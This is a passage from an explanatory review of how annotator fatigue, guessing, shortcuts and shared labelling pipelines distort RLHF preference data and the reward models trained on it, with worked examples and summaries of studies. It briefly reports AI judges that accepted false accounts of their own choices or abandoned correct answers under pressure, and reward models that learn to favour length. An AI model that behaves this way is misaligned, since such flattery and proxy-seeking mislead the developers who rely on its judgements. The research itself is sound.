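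A changing workforce can lower average accuracy even if no annotator gets worse. Suppose 100 annotators choose the better response 73% of the time, and the company adds 200 newcomers who choose it 56.5% of the time. If everyone labels the same number of pairs, the average drops to 62%. The company can detect this by tracking the same annotators over time, provided it also counts those who leave.

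A real change of mind is harder to recognise. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each patient had eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Participants could take part in up to five sessions of 60 choices each, with up to three days between sessions. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order of the features and the patients' left-right positions reshuffled so that people wouldn't recognise the pairs. The analysis covers the 404 participants who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

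On average, participants departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. The most stable pairs had seven features favouring one patient and one favouring the other. The figures sound low partly because whichever answer a participant gave more often counts as usual. Even someone who flipped a coin for all ten showings of a pair would depart from their usual answer only about 38% of the time.

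Keswani and colleagues argue that the changes weren't just random noise. People's answers were less stable on pairs they found difficult and when they weighed more features. Their answers were also slightly less stable when they took longer. We would expect the opposite if haste were the main cause.

About half of the participants (196 people) belonged to groups whose choices came to depend on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have grown tired and dropped the features that mattered less to them, or they may have worked out what they cared about by making choices. A company would want to discard the later answers if participants were tired and the earlier ones if they were still working out their preferences, but Keswani and colleagues conclude that it can't tell from the choices alone which to discard.

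Showing the same pair twice in each session helps identify some changes. Someone who changed their mind between Monday and Thursday should give one answer both times on Monday and the other both times on Thursday. A distracted person will sometimes give both answers on the same day. Repeating pairs doesn't distinguish fatigue from learning in the people who simplified how they judge, because both would make their answers more consistent.

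### Answers with no preference behind them

Some labels may never have reflected a genuine preference. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes genuine preferences from three other kinds of answer. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but responds because the task requires it. A constructed preference is one the person forms on the spot from whatever stands out. A measurement artefact comes from a problem with the task, such as a misunderstanding of what to rate.

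The researchers looked in PRISM for cases where one person had rated the same response to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They found 44 and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Such an answer can seem either balanced or evasive.

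Inattention could produce the same scores. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks, and that they vary with the content and wording of the prompt. The first point is only moderately strong, because people can pass most checks and still lapse between them. The second is partly a matter of definition, because the researchers treat an unstable rating as a non-attitude when the content gives no basis for a preference. A carelessly placed slider on "Hello" would therefore count as a non-attitude.

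They also found that inconsistency can change the conclusions drawn from a dataset. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, the more consistent half of annotators gave ratings 13.2 points higher on average. Removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that the errors lean towards permissiveness instead of cancelling out. But careless ratings could have the same effect. If most prompts deserve high scores, random ratings pull the average down towards 50. People who rate almost everything near 100 also can't vary much in their ratings, so they are less likely to look inconsistent. Some verdicts would also flip if the company removed the same number of annotators at random, especially where the vote was close. The 18.6% shows how much depends on whose labels a company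 keeps, but it doesn't establish why the removed annotators were inconsistent.

If the company asks annotators why they chose as they did, their answers may be unreliable, as Wu (2026) suggests in *Aligning to Illusions*. Fifty people on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses and explained some of their choices on a separate page. Four times per person, that page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants did not report the swap in 182 of 200 cases (91%), and 39 people reported none. One participant, who had chosen an accurate explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, was shown the rejected reply, which called Lucifer a planet, and praised it as specific and accurate.

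Psychologists call this choice blindness, though some of these participants may have noticed the swaps and said nothing. Nine who hadn't objected to any swap described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Someone who had only skimmed both responses would also have trouble noticing a swap, so the experiment can't distinguish weak preferences from low effort. It does show that a fluent explanation is poor evidence that a label reflects careful judgement.

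Wu found related problems in AI judges after testing 15 models, most of which are now well behind the leading ones. Nine almost never accepted a false statement about which response they had chosen, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. But when the experimenter stated their choice correctly and urged them to reconsider, most models usually changed it.

### Designs that separate the causes

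To separate β from the gap, a company needs to hold one of them still. Each cause then predicts a different pattern:

| Cause | Same pairs repeated through the campaign | Fresh annotators on late pairs | Old and new outputs in the same week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less effort | Choices move towards 50–50 | Better than the veterans | Veterans do worse than before on both |
| Harder comparisons | No change | No better than the veterans | Veterans do worse only on new outputs |
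| New instructions | Choices jump on a known date, some away from 50–50 | Similar to the veterans, given the same instructions | Some old outputs get different labels from before |
| Change of mind | People settle on a different answer | Different choices from the veterans | Some old outputs get different labels from before |
| No real preference | People are inconsistent from the start | No better than the veterans | Inconsistent labels on both |

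**Repeated anchor pairs.** An anchor pair is one that the company brings back unchanged throughout the campaign. Its gap stays the same, so the ratio of late to early log-odds of agreement gives the change in β. If agreement on anchors also falls from 73% to 62%, β has halved. If it stays at 73% while agreement on new pairs falls to 62%, the new pairs' gaps have halved. If agreement on anchors falls to 68%, their log-odds drop from about 1 to about 0.75, so β has fallen by a quarter and the new pairs' gaps must have shrunk by about a third (0.5 / 0.75 = 0.67).

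Reduced effort shrinks the log-odds of every anchor by roughly the same factor. A new preference for short answers would instead move some anchors towards 50–50 and others away from it. A new habit of picking the longer answer would also have a mixed effect, so the company should include some anchors where the longer answer is clearly wrong. Errors concentrated on those pairs suggest that labellers are using length as a shortcut.

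An anchor doesn't need an official answer, but the company has to choose its reference carefully. Suppose it treats the majority of five early labels as the right answer for each pair, and each annotator always has a 73% chance of choosing the better response. The early labels will match that majority about 76% of the time, because they helped to determine it, while later labels will match it only about 67% of the time. Agreement would fall by nine points even though the annotators were as accurate as before. Using a separate panel to set the reference avoids this problem.

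Annotators may also remember an anchor and repeat their earlier answer, which would hide a decline. To prevent this, half of the workforce can see one set of anchors early and a second set late, while the other half sees them in the reverse order. Detecting a fall from 73% to 62% takes roughly 290 anchor labels at each end of the campaign (with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing the fall), and more if the labels depend on one another. Collecting that many is feasible across a workforce but difficult from a single annotator.

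**Randomised order.** If the company shuffles all the pairs before anyone starts, as in the travel surveys, any fall in agreement has to come from the annotators. A campaign that keeps training new models can't do this because the later responses don't exist yet, but it can shuffle each week's pairs. If agreement falls during each week and recovers every Monday, that points to fatigue. A slow decline from week to week could still come from the annotators, the new models' improvement, or both.

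**Fresh annotators on late pairs.** A company can give a random sample of week-ten pairs to newcomers. If newcomers choose the better response 73% of the time and veterans 62%, the pairs haven't become too hard, and reduced effort by the veterans is the most likely explanation. If newcomers also score 62%, harder pairs become a more likely explanation. However, newcomers have had less practice and may try harder because they expect frequent checks. Giving them some old pairs too helps. If they score 70% on old pairs and 60% on late ones, their log-odds fall from 0.85 to 0.41, so the gaps between responses have roughly halved, however precise the newcomers are.

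Veteran labellers can label old and new pairs in one shuffled batch. If their agreement is still 73% on the old pairs and 62% on the new ones, the new pairs are probably harder. If it has fallen on both, reduced effort is a better explanation. But this assumes that they read both kinds with the same care. They might read short old responses fully and skim long new ones, and then reduced effort would look like greater difficulty. The company could check by paying for more time on a random half of the new pairs. If agreement rises there, reduced effort was at least part of the problem.

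Few public datasets can be used for these tests. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that widely used ones lack the necessary repeated items, reworded items or timing information. They argue that even a small set of repeated items would help.

### What response times add

We can also use response times to separate β from the gap, with the drift-diffusion model from psychology. The model treats a decision as a running tally of evidence that drifts towards the better response but also varies at random. The drift is faster when the gap is larger. The person decides when the tally reaches a boundary on either side. A cautious person sets the boundaries far apart and so gathers more evidence.

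Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, write the chance of choosing A as σ(2bv), where b is the distance to each boundary and v is the drift speed. This is the Bradley–Terry model with 2b in place of β and v in place of the gap. Choices alone again give only the product bv, but b and v affect decision time differently. The average decision time is (b/v) × tanh(bv), where tanh is a curve that rises from 0 towards 1.

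Suppose an annotator starts with b = 0.5 and v = 1, chooses the better response 73% of the time and takes four minutes on average, ignoring reading time:

| Change | Chooses the better response | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 4 min |
| Caution halves (b = 0.25) | 62% | 1 min 4 s |
| Gap halves (v = 0.5) | 62% | 4 min 14 s |

The last two rows have the same choices but very different times. An annotator who has become hasty speeds up a great deal, while one who faces harder pairs slows down slightly.

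Most researchers who add response times to preference learning want to measure how strong preferences are, not how careful people are. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) relies on the finding that people decide faster when their preference is stronger. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) fixes the boundaries at ½ and −½, so it assumes that caution never changes. This is risky if effort changes over time. In the example, if an analyst keeps b at 0.5 after the annotator's caution has halved and estimates v from the average choice divided by the average time, the analyst will mistake the reduced caution for a doubling of the gap.

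Echenique and colleagues estimate the boundary from the data, but they assume that everyone has the same one. If people differ in caution in ways the data don't record, the estimate moves towards the boundary of the least cautious people in the group as the data grow. They suggest estimating a separate boundary for each known group, such as each type of task. A company could estimate one for each week to look for changes over time.

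Tired annotators don't always speed up. In the attention experiment in *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement*, people became worse at detecting targets and also took longer over their correct responses. In the drift-diffusion model, taking in evidence more slowly lowers the drift rate, v, and so does a harder pair. Response times can therefore help to distinguish haste from difficulty, but not fatigue from difficulty.

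The model also fits long texts poorly, because annotators spend much of their time reading. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) examined response times in MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot responses. A typical annotator's response time had a correlation of 0.47 with text length but only −0.08 with agreement between annotators, which the researchers used as a sign of a clear preference. On RewardBench 2, a public test, reward models that used response times to judge preference strength scored 47.2%, compared with 47.7% for models given random strength values and 52.6% for ordinary Bradley–Terry models. The researchers suggest that some consistently fast annotators may have given poor labels, which their method would have treated as strong preferences.

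Labelling speed didn't predict disagreement among the Setswana students. This is unsurprising, because annotators may be fast when a pair is easy, the text is short, or they are well practised or careless, and slow when they are reading closely or have stepped away from the screen.

Timings are much more informative on anchor pairs, because the length and the gap stay the same. If annotators get faster on anchors and their agreement holds, they have probably improved with practice. If they get faster and their agreement falls towards 50–50, they are probably rushing. If they slow down and their agreement falls, they may be tired or distracted, and the company can check whether a break helps.

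## What declining effort does to the trained reward model

If annotators become less precise by the same amount on every pair, the reward model still ranks responses correctly. It can rank them incorrectly when careless labels fall mainly on particular kinds of response, or when annotators use a shortcut instead of reading the responses.

### When only the scale shrinks

Suppose every annotator works at β = 0.25, and three responses have true scores of 1, 0.5 and 0. The log-odds of each choice are a quarter of the true gap, so the fitted scores are 0.25, 0.125 and 0, which preserves the order. Xing (2026) proves in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that this holds in general. If β is the same on all pairs and nothing else influences the choices, the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly and only the scale is wrong.

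The company loses precision, but it can recover it by collecting roughly 1/β² times as many labels. It needs 11 labels at β = 1 and about 170 at β = 0.25 for a majority vote to pick the better of two responses with a gap of 1, with at most a 5% chance of error.

For some purposes the order is enough. A developer who generates many responses and keeps the one with the highest score will keep the same one after every score shrinks to a quarter. Reinforcement learning is different, because it weighs the reward against the penalty for moving away from the starting model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* gives the best possible outcome of this trade-off. With τ as the strength of the penalty, it is

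new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / τ)

Suppose the starting model gives a good answer to a question 10% of the time and a poor one 90% of the time, the true gap is 2, and τ = 1. Training multiplies the odds of the good answer by e², or 7.4, which raises its share to 45%. If annotators work at β = 0.5, the fitted gap is 1, and the share rises to only 23%.

Halving τ would undo this, and a developer who chooses τ by testing the finished chatbot might halve it without knowing the labels were poor. But if annotators labelled coding questions at β = 1 and medical questions at β = 0.25, no single τ would correct both. With the same starting point and true gap, the chatbot would give good answers to 45% of coding questions but only 15% of medical ones, even though the reward model ranks the answers to every question correctly.

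Guessing is more harmful than imprecision because it compresses large gaps more than small ones. Suppose all annotators guess on half of pairs (η = 0.5). When they compare a response worth 4 with one worth 0, the fitted gap is 1.05. When they compare a response worth 3 with one worth 1.5, and the response worth 1.5 with the one worth 0, each fitted gap is 0.66. The response worth 3 therefore scores 1.32, above the response worth 4, which scores 1.05. Comparing the top two directly would correct the order here, but annotators may never do so.

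### How the order can reverse

Differences in precision can reverse the order of responses even if nobody guesses. Suppose responses A, B and C have true scores of 1, 0 and 0.5, and annotators never compare A with C. They compare C with B early in the campaign, when their precision is β = 1, and choose C 62% of the time. They compare A with B late, at β = 0.25, and choose A 56% of the time.

A model that doesn't correct for drift converts these percentages directly into scores of C = 0.5 and A = 0.25. It ranks C above A, although A is really twice as far above B as C is. Collecting a million more labels in the same way would only make the company more certain of the wrong order.

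Comparing A with C would help, but how much depends on when annotators do it. If all three pairs get equal numbers of labels, comparing A with C early ranks A first again, at about 0.5 to C's 0.25, while comparing them late leaves the two almost equal.

Comparisons can produce the wrong ranking even when they cover every pair and the majority is right on each one. Xing gives an example with three responses worth 2, 1 and 0. Suppose annotators prefer the best response to each of the others 60% of the time, but prefer the middle one to the worst 88% of the time, perhaps because the worst has an obvious flaw when the two are side by side. The Bradley–Terry fit gives the middle response a score of 1.11 and the best one 0.98. The fit has to summarise three percentages with only two gaps between scores, and the 88% raises the middle response's score above the best one's.

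This kind of error occurs when the time of labelling is correlated with what annotators label. If the company shuffles all its pairs, each has the same chance of a careful or a careless label, and drift shrinks all the gaps between reward scores by the same rule. A campaign like Llama 2's cannot be shuffled as a whole, because newer models wrote the later responses. If effort falls over such a campaign, the reward model will underestimate the differences between the newest responses, which are usually the best. It will also underestimate the differences between medical responses if the medical pairs arrive last.

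A reward model scores text by its features, so declining effort can distort how it ranks two responses even if annotators never compared them with the same third response. Suppose accuracy is worth 1 point and politeness is worth 0.5. Annotators label pairs that differ in politeness early and pairs that differ in accuracy late, when lower effort halves the value the model learns. The model then learns 0.5 for politeness but only 0.25 for accuracy. It will score a polite wrong answer above a curt correct one, even if no annotator ever compared two such answers.

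### When annotators use a shortcut

Random errors weaken what the reward model learns about quality, but when annotators rely on a shortcut, the model learns to reward the shortcut. Suppose a concise answer is better than a long one by 1 point. Early annotators work at β = 1 and slightly prefer length, by 0.2 in log-odds, so they favour the concise answer by 0.8. Late annotators work at β = 0.25 and prefer length by 0.5, so they favour the long answer by 0.25. A reward model trained on the late labels learns to score the long answer higher.

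This error does not worsen the model's fit. Xing shows that if a habit adds a fixed bonus to each response, such as a bonus for length, a set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce the choices exactly. Each score is β times the true reward plus the bonus. When β falls, the bonus makes up more of the score even if the habit is no stronger.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make a similar distinction in their work on annotator strain. Independent swings around a stable judgement average out as the dataset grows, but a lasting shift in one direction does not, even if each annotator is affected separately. They present this as a hypothesis to test, without data from real annotators.

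### Feedback as a measurement limited by attention

Xing treats each label as a measurement whose strength depends on how much attention the annotator gave that pair. On this view, a 50–50 split may mean that the responses are equally good, or that one is much better but few annotators noticed, for example because the other is fluent and its error is subtle. The standard reward model treats both cases as a reward gap of zero. The second case is more worrying for safety because the flaws that matter most may be the hardest to see.

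Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models. If a single set of scores explains the votes, and one model leads a second by 0.5 in log-odds while the second leads a third by 0.5, then the first must lead the third by 1. Uneven attention would usually break this rule. After dropping ties and rarely compared pairs, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. No set of scores could account for about 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds. Chance alone would produce 2.5% on average, and a share this large less than 1% of the time.

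The misfit is small. The best set of scores loses about 0.003 bits of information per vote, and part of that is sampling noise. The evidence weakens when ties count as half a win for each side (p = 0.06). Xing acknowledges that pooling different prompts and voters could produce the same pattern, since one model may win mostly on code and another on letters. The study therefore shows that a single score per model doesn't quite fit, but not that inattention is the reason.

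A good fit wouldn't rule out the problem either. The example with A, B and C would pass this test, because A and C are never compared and so no result could contradict the other two comparisons. A consistent habit of judging by length would also pass.

Xing's second case study gives more direct evidence that precision varies. Twenty-five people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, so the true gap was known. Their fitted precision ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. If people this different label different topics, the order could reverse without anyone's effort changing. However, judging angles is much simpler than comparing long answers, and the range reflects differences in eyesight and skill as well as effort.

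### Experiments with noisy labels

Researchers usually study label noise by corrupting some of the labels in an existing dataset and training on the result. Earlier work reviewed by Wu suggested that reward models still perform well when up to 30% or 40% of labels are randomly reversed. Wu's own 2026 experiments show that this depends on how performance is measured.

Wu swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on 0% to 50% of 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's public dataset, then trained two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. *Beyond Binary Preferences*, also from 2026, replaced labels with random ones instead. The table puts both on one scale by counting each swapped label as two random ones.

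| Experiment | Labels altered | Equivalent share of guesses | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu, smaller model | 10% swapped | 20% | Accuracy falls by 0.9 percentage points |
| Wu, smaller model | 16% swapped | 33% | Average gap between chosen and rejected responses halves |
| Wu, larger model | 33% swapped | 65% | Average gap halves |
| *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) | 50% random | 50% | Accuracy on the RewardBench test falls from 84.3% to 75.7% |
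| *Beyond Binary Preferences* | 100% random | 100% | Accuracy falls to 53.2%, close to chance |

Accuracy falls much less than the size of the gaps, as we would expect if noise mainly shrinks the scale. A company that checks only accuracy could miss a large loss of signal. Halving the gaps took about twice as much noise in the larger model. Both models are tiny by current standards, so modern reward models may tolerate more noise, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

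Wu also tested the corrupted reward models on a practical task, choosing the best of several responses. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 responses and a corrupted reward model picked the one it scored highest, which the uncorrupted reward model then scored. The benefit of picking shrank as corruption increased and disappeared at 50%, as expected, since labels swapped half the time contain no information. More worryingly, the corrupted models' own scores kept rising as they chose from more responses, so a developer who watched only those scores would see steady improvement.

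The damage also depended on which labels were wrong. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, the smaller model disagreed with its uncorrupted version on 40% of test pairs. Disagreement was 23% when the 30% with the largest gaps were swapped, and 20% when a random 30% were. The 40% figure probably overstates the effect of tired annotators, who would guess on close pairs and get about half right. Wu reversed every label on those pairs, which teaches the model a consistent wrong rule and is closer to what would happen if annotators used a shortcut.

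Training a language model directly on the labels may be more fragile. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) found that the accuracy of DPO and similar methods dropped sharply as the share of reversed labels rose. The drop was steepest on the dataset where chosen responses were much better than rejected ones.

None of these experiments starts from perfect labels. In *PLC-DPO* (2026), an independent reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels in a dataset before the researchers added any noise. Some of those disagreements are presumably the reward model's mistakes or matters of taste, but the true noise rate in such experiments is higher than the added rate. The added noise is also unrelated to when annotators labelled each pair, so the experiments measure the milder form of the problem and provide little evidence of how often drift reverses a ranking in practice.

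### Corrections during fitting

A developer who already has the labels can change how the reward model uses them. The table shows several corrections applied to the earlier example, where C should score 0.5 and A should score 1.

| Correction | Score for A | Score for C | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | Precision is the same on all pairs |
| Separate β for each period | 1.00 | 0.50 | The company knows how far β fell |
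| Half weight for late labels | 0.25 | 0.50 | Early labels cover the same comparisons |
| Robust loss (λ = 0.5) | 0.45 | 0.83 | Bad labels are rare |
| Same 10% error rate for all labels | 0.31 | 0.63 | Errors are equally common everywhere |
| Removing all labels against the majority | No finite score | No finite score | Minority labels are mistakes |

Only the separate β restores the order.

**A separate β by annotator and period** works because dividing the late log-odds by the late β gives A a value of 0.25 / 0.25 = 1. But the labels in the example fit equally well if β never fell and A is worth 0.25, so the company needs outside information, such as repeated anchor pairs, to tell these cases apart. The estimate of late β doesn't have to be exact, but it must be below 0.5 to correctly rank A above C.

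Joint estimation can supply these numbers if each annotator has enough labels in each period. If not, a company could fit one curve for the whole workforce, with small adjustments for individuals. A separate β won't correct a shortcut such as favouring longer responses, because it only rescales the labels, including the part that comes from length.

**Down-weighting late labels** changes how much influence a label has without changing what the model infers from it. In the example, A's score comes entirely from late labels, so it stays at 0.25 at any weight above zero. Down-weighting helps only when early labels cover the same comparisons. If annotators had compared A with B 100 times early and 100 times late, equal weights would give A a score of 0.60, and counting each late label as a tenth of an early one would raise it to 0.92.

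*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) takes the opposite approach, giving older labels less weight because people's preferences may have changed since. With a discount of 10% a week, a label from ten weeks ago counts about a third as much as a new one. The method outperformed ordinary DPO in simulations where preferences changed, and matched it where they didn't. But if the problem is falling effort, it gives the most weight to the least careful labels. A company has to find out whether preferences or effort have changed before choosing which labels to favour.

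A single discount schedule also suits some annotators badly. Mou and colleagues saw one crowd worker improve before declining, and a steady discount would penalise such a worker's best labels.

**Robust losses** limit the influence of labels that look wrong. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) adds an adjustable term to each label's log-odds, which can account for a choice that contradicts the scores. A penalty, λ, keeps most of these terms at zero. This limits the force with which any label can push the scores to λ. A label for a response scored 3 points below the alternative would normally push with a force of 0.95, but setting λ to 0.5 reduces that to 0.5.

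Bukharin and colleagues prove that their method recovers the true rewards as the dataset grows, provided the number of bad labels grows more slowly than the total. A few malicious annotators in a growing workforce might satisfy this condition, but a workforce that guesses on a fifth of all pairs would not, because bad labels would grow as fast as the dataset. The method still beat standard training in three simulated robot tasks with widespread noise, including choices at the equivalent of β = 1/3. The noise in those tasks followed the same rule throughout, so the tests don't cover the order-reversal problem.

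Other loss functions assume a known error rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of DPO that subtracts the expected contribution of reversed labels. If 10% of labels are reversed, this loss gives each recorded choice a weight of 1.125 and the opposite choice a weight of −0.125. At a 40% error rate the weights become 3 and −2, which greatly magnifies chance variation, and at 50% the formula divides by zero. The guide suggests that rates of 5% to 20% cover most real datasets.

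A single error rate for all labels can't correct for drift. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) makes a similar criticism of most existing methods, because ambiguous prompts produce more errors than clear ones. *When Human Preferences Flip* lets the chance of a reversed label depend on features such as length. A developer could add the labelling date to those features, but the model would again need anchors to tell more frequent errors from smaller gaps between responses.

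The developer can account for shortcuts by including the suspected habit in the formula. *RSI Arena* (2026), which ranks AI models by human votes, estimates how much voters favour longer and more heavily formatted answers and removes that effect from the ratings. It does this separately for each of its two stages, and a company could do the same for each week of labelling. If the weight on length rises from 0.2 to 0.5 on comparable pairs, the increase is probably a shortcut. The original 0.2 is harder to interpret, because longer answers are sometimes more useful, and removing the whole effect would penalise them.

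### What filtering removes

Filtering deletes suspicious labels before training. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four datasets, using DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The best overall method removed a label if more than half of six reward models disagreed with it. It gave the highest average reward on all four datasets, for example 7.29 on Anthropic's data compared with 6.00 without cleaning. Removing labels generally worked better than reversing them, which makes sense because wrongly removing a label does less harm than wrongly reversing it.

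But cleaning often made the results worse. On one dataset, HelpSteer2, eight of the 13 methods scored lower than no cleaning. On another, PKU-SafeRLHF, removing labels that most of the committee rejected raised the average reward from 6.32 to 8.48, while removing only those that all six members rejected lowered it to 3.27. It is hard to see why the more cautious filter would lower the reward so much, so some of these differences may come from unstable training. The final scores also came from another reward model, which may rate responses similarly to the committee, and this would inflate the winning method's score.

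Filters miss many bad labels too. *PLC-DPO* estimates how likely each label is to be reversed. In a test with 20% of the labels deliberately reversed, its estimate was higher for a randomly chosen reversed label than for a randomly chosen untouched one only 73% of the time. A filter of that quality would have to delete many good labels to catch most of the bad ones.

The good labels that the filter deletes come disproportionately from people with minority preferences. Suppose 70% of careful readers prefer a blunt answer and 30% prefer a gentle one, which implies a reward gap of 0.85. If the filter removes half of the minority's labels, the blunt answer's share rises to 82% and the gap to 1.54. Reinforcement learning then pushes the chatbot further towards bluntness, even though neither preference is a mistake. This could affect a large part of a dataset, since Wu cites research that found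 diverging preferences with systematic causes in more than 30% of examples.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates each annotator's reliability by assuming that every comparison has one true preference. As a result, it can give less weight to careful annotators with minority tastes, as joint estimation of β can.

Judging annotators by their own consistency is fairer to minorities, but a strict threshold would remove most annotators. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found that the median annotator in PRISM gave conflicting scores on more than half of the similar prompts they rated.

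*Labels have Human Values* (2026) keeps the labels and gives groups with different values their own rewards and noise levels. A small group with consistent preferences then doesn't look noisy just because it disagrees with a larger one. The developer has to identify the groups first and still has to decide whose preferences the chatbot should follow when the groups disagree.

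## How shared labelling pipelines make labels depend on one another

Averaging over many annotators removes a lot of error if their mistakes are unrelated. Cox reports that one contractor who deliberately gave bad ratings doubted it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating prompts too. But if those people have the same instructions and deadline and use the same chatbot, they may all make the same mistake, and extra labels won't correct it.

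### When agreement is evidence of quality

Standard training assumes that labels are independent given the items compared, so one label doesn't help to predict another for someone who already knows the scores. For two annotators who compare the same pair, this means

P(both choose A) = P(first chooses A) × P(second chooses A)

where each probability on the right depends only on the reward gap. The same rule has to hold for labels on different pairs.

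Labels can be independent even when annotators agree almost all the time. Suppose response A correctly explains how to take headache tablets and response B is in the wrong language, so each annotator has a 98% chance of choosing A. If nine annotators have chosen A, the chance that a tenth will do so is still 98%, because the difference in quality fully explains their agreement.

Now suppose that the two responses are equally good but A is longer. The Bradley–Terry formula gives A a 50% chance of being chosen. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance that someone has told the annotators' chat group that reviewers accept longer answers, in which case every annotator chooses A. An observer who doesn't know whether this tip was shared should give the first annotator a 60% chance of choosing A (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5). After one vote for A, the chance that the next annotator chooses A is 67%, and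 after nine votes for A in a row it is 99.6%. These votes are evidence that the tip was shared, not that A is better, but a reward model that treats them as independent will score A much higher.

If an observer knew for certain that every labeller followed the tip to choose the longer response, one label would no longer help to predict another. The labels would be statistically independent, but they would all favour the longer response. Labels can therefore be biased without being dependent, and a company needs different remedies for the two problems.

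*Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) formalises the independence assumption for people who classify texts. Under this assumption, a coder's errors are unrelated to both the text's content and its true label. A habit of choosing longer answers violates this assumption, because the errors it causes all fall on pairs where the shorter answer is better.

### Many labels from one person or one ranking

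The simplest source of dependence is one person labelling many pairs. *Surrogate Representation Inference* gives the example of a coder who records both a speaker's party and the tone of the speech. The errors in the two labels can be related even when the text is known. An annotator who likes confident answers could similarly make related errors on thousands of medical and legal questions.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a test OpenAI ran while developing InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Researchers divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of choices by labellers they had trained on and 69.6% by labellers they hadn't. The gap suggests that labels from the same people reflect those people's habits as well as the responses. The gap is small,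 but it would not reveal a habit common to all five groups, which would have helped the models equally in both tests.

In the same project, one judgement could produce many labels. To save time, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and the researchers converted each ranking into pairs. Four responses give six pairs, and nine give 36. But a labeller who ranks A above B and B above C has already ranked A above C. There are 362,880 ways to rank nine responses, compared with nearly 69 billion ways to label 36 pairs separately.

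An annotator who stops paying attention during a ranking also spoils all the pairwise labels taken from it. If they put nine responses in random order, the number of correctly ordered pairs has a variance of 23, compared with 9 for 36 independent coin flips. The share of the 36 labels that are correct therefore varies as much as it would for about 14 independent guesses.

When the InstructGPT researchers shuffled all the pairs of responses into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, learning peculiarities of the training examples that didn't carry over to new ones. This happened partly because each response appeared in several pairs, so the model was trained on the same text repeatedly. The researchers solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging them. Lambert adds that without this averaging, prompts with more responses would have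 dominated training because they produced more pairs.

Averaging gives every prompt the same total weight, so a ranking of nine counts as much as a ranking of four. In the coin-flip comparison, the ranking of nine was equivalent to about 14 separate labels, and the ranking of four to about four. Averaging therefore stops long rankings from dominating, but it probably gives them too little weight.

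### One workplace and one deadline

Annotators who never compare answers can still make related errors because they work under the same conditions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to label data for InstructGPT. They went through the same onboarding, followed the same detailed instructions and asked questions in a shared chat room. One reply there about how to treat long disclaimers could have changed all of their labels at once.

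Shared instructions aren't always a problem. If a company tells all labellers to prefer safe answers to complete ones, and wants its chatbot to behave that way, the scores should reflect that instruction. The instruction makes labels depend on one another if it changes partway through a campaign or if vendors interpret it differently. It is also a problem if the company later presents the labels as evidence of what the public prefers.

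Changes to pay and deadlines can affect everyone on a project at once. A communications expert whom Bianet calls Victoria worked through a broker for a leading AI lab. Soon after she began, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over, while the workforce tripled. This is one worker's account, but such a rule would give all the labellers on a project a reason to start skimming at the same time. Experienced labellers could become less careful just as many new ones joined.

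### Annotators who ask a chatbot

When annotators ask the same chatbot for advice, they can repeat the same mistakes even if they have never met. Cox reports that two of the contractors 404 Media interviewed about OpenAI's projects said people had lost the work for using AI, and one said it happened "all the time". An internal document tells reviewers not to use AI-detection tools, because they are unreliable, and not to explain to annotators why they are under suspicion. Mercor says it prohibits AI use and immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

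HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* describes New Scientist interviews with AI trainers who use chatbots against the rules. One worker, identified as Carol, first used AI to check her work against the guidelines because she feared losing her income. Eventually she found it easier to pass everything through a chatbot. Another, Bob, used AI himself and was then promoted to a job that involved catching others who did.

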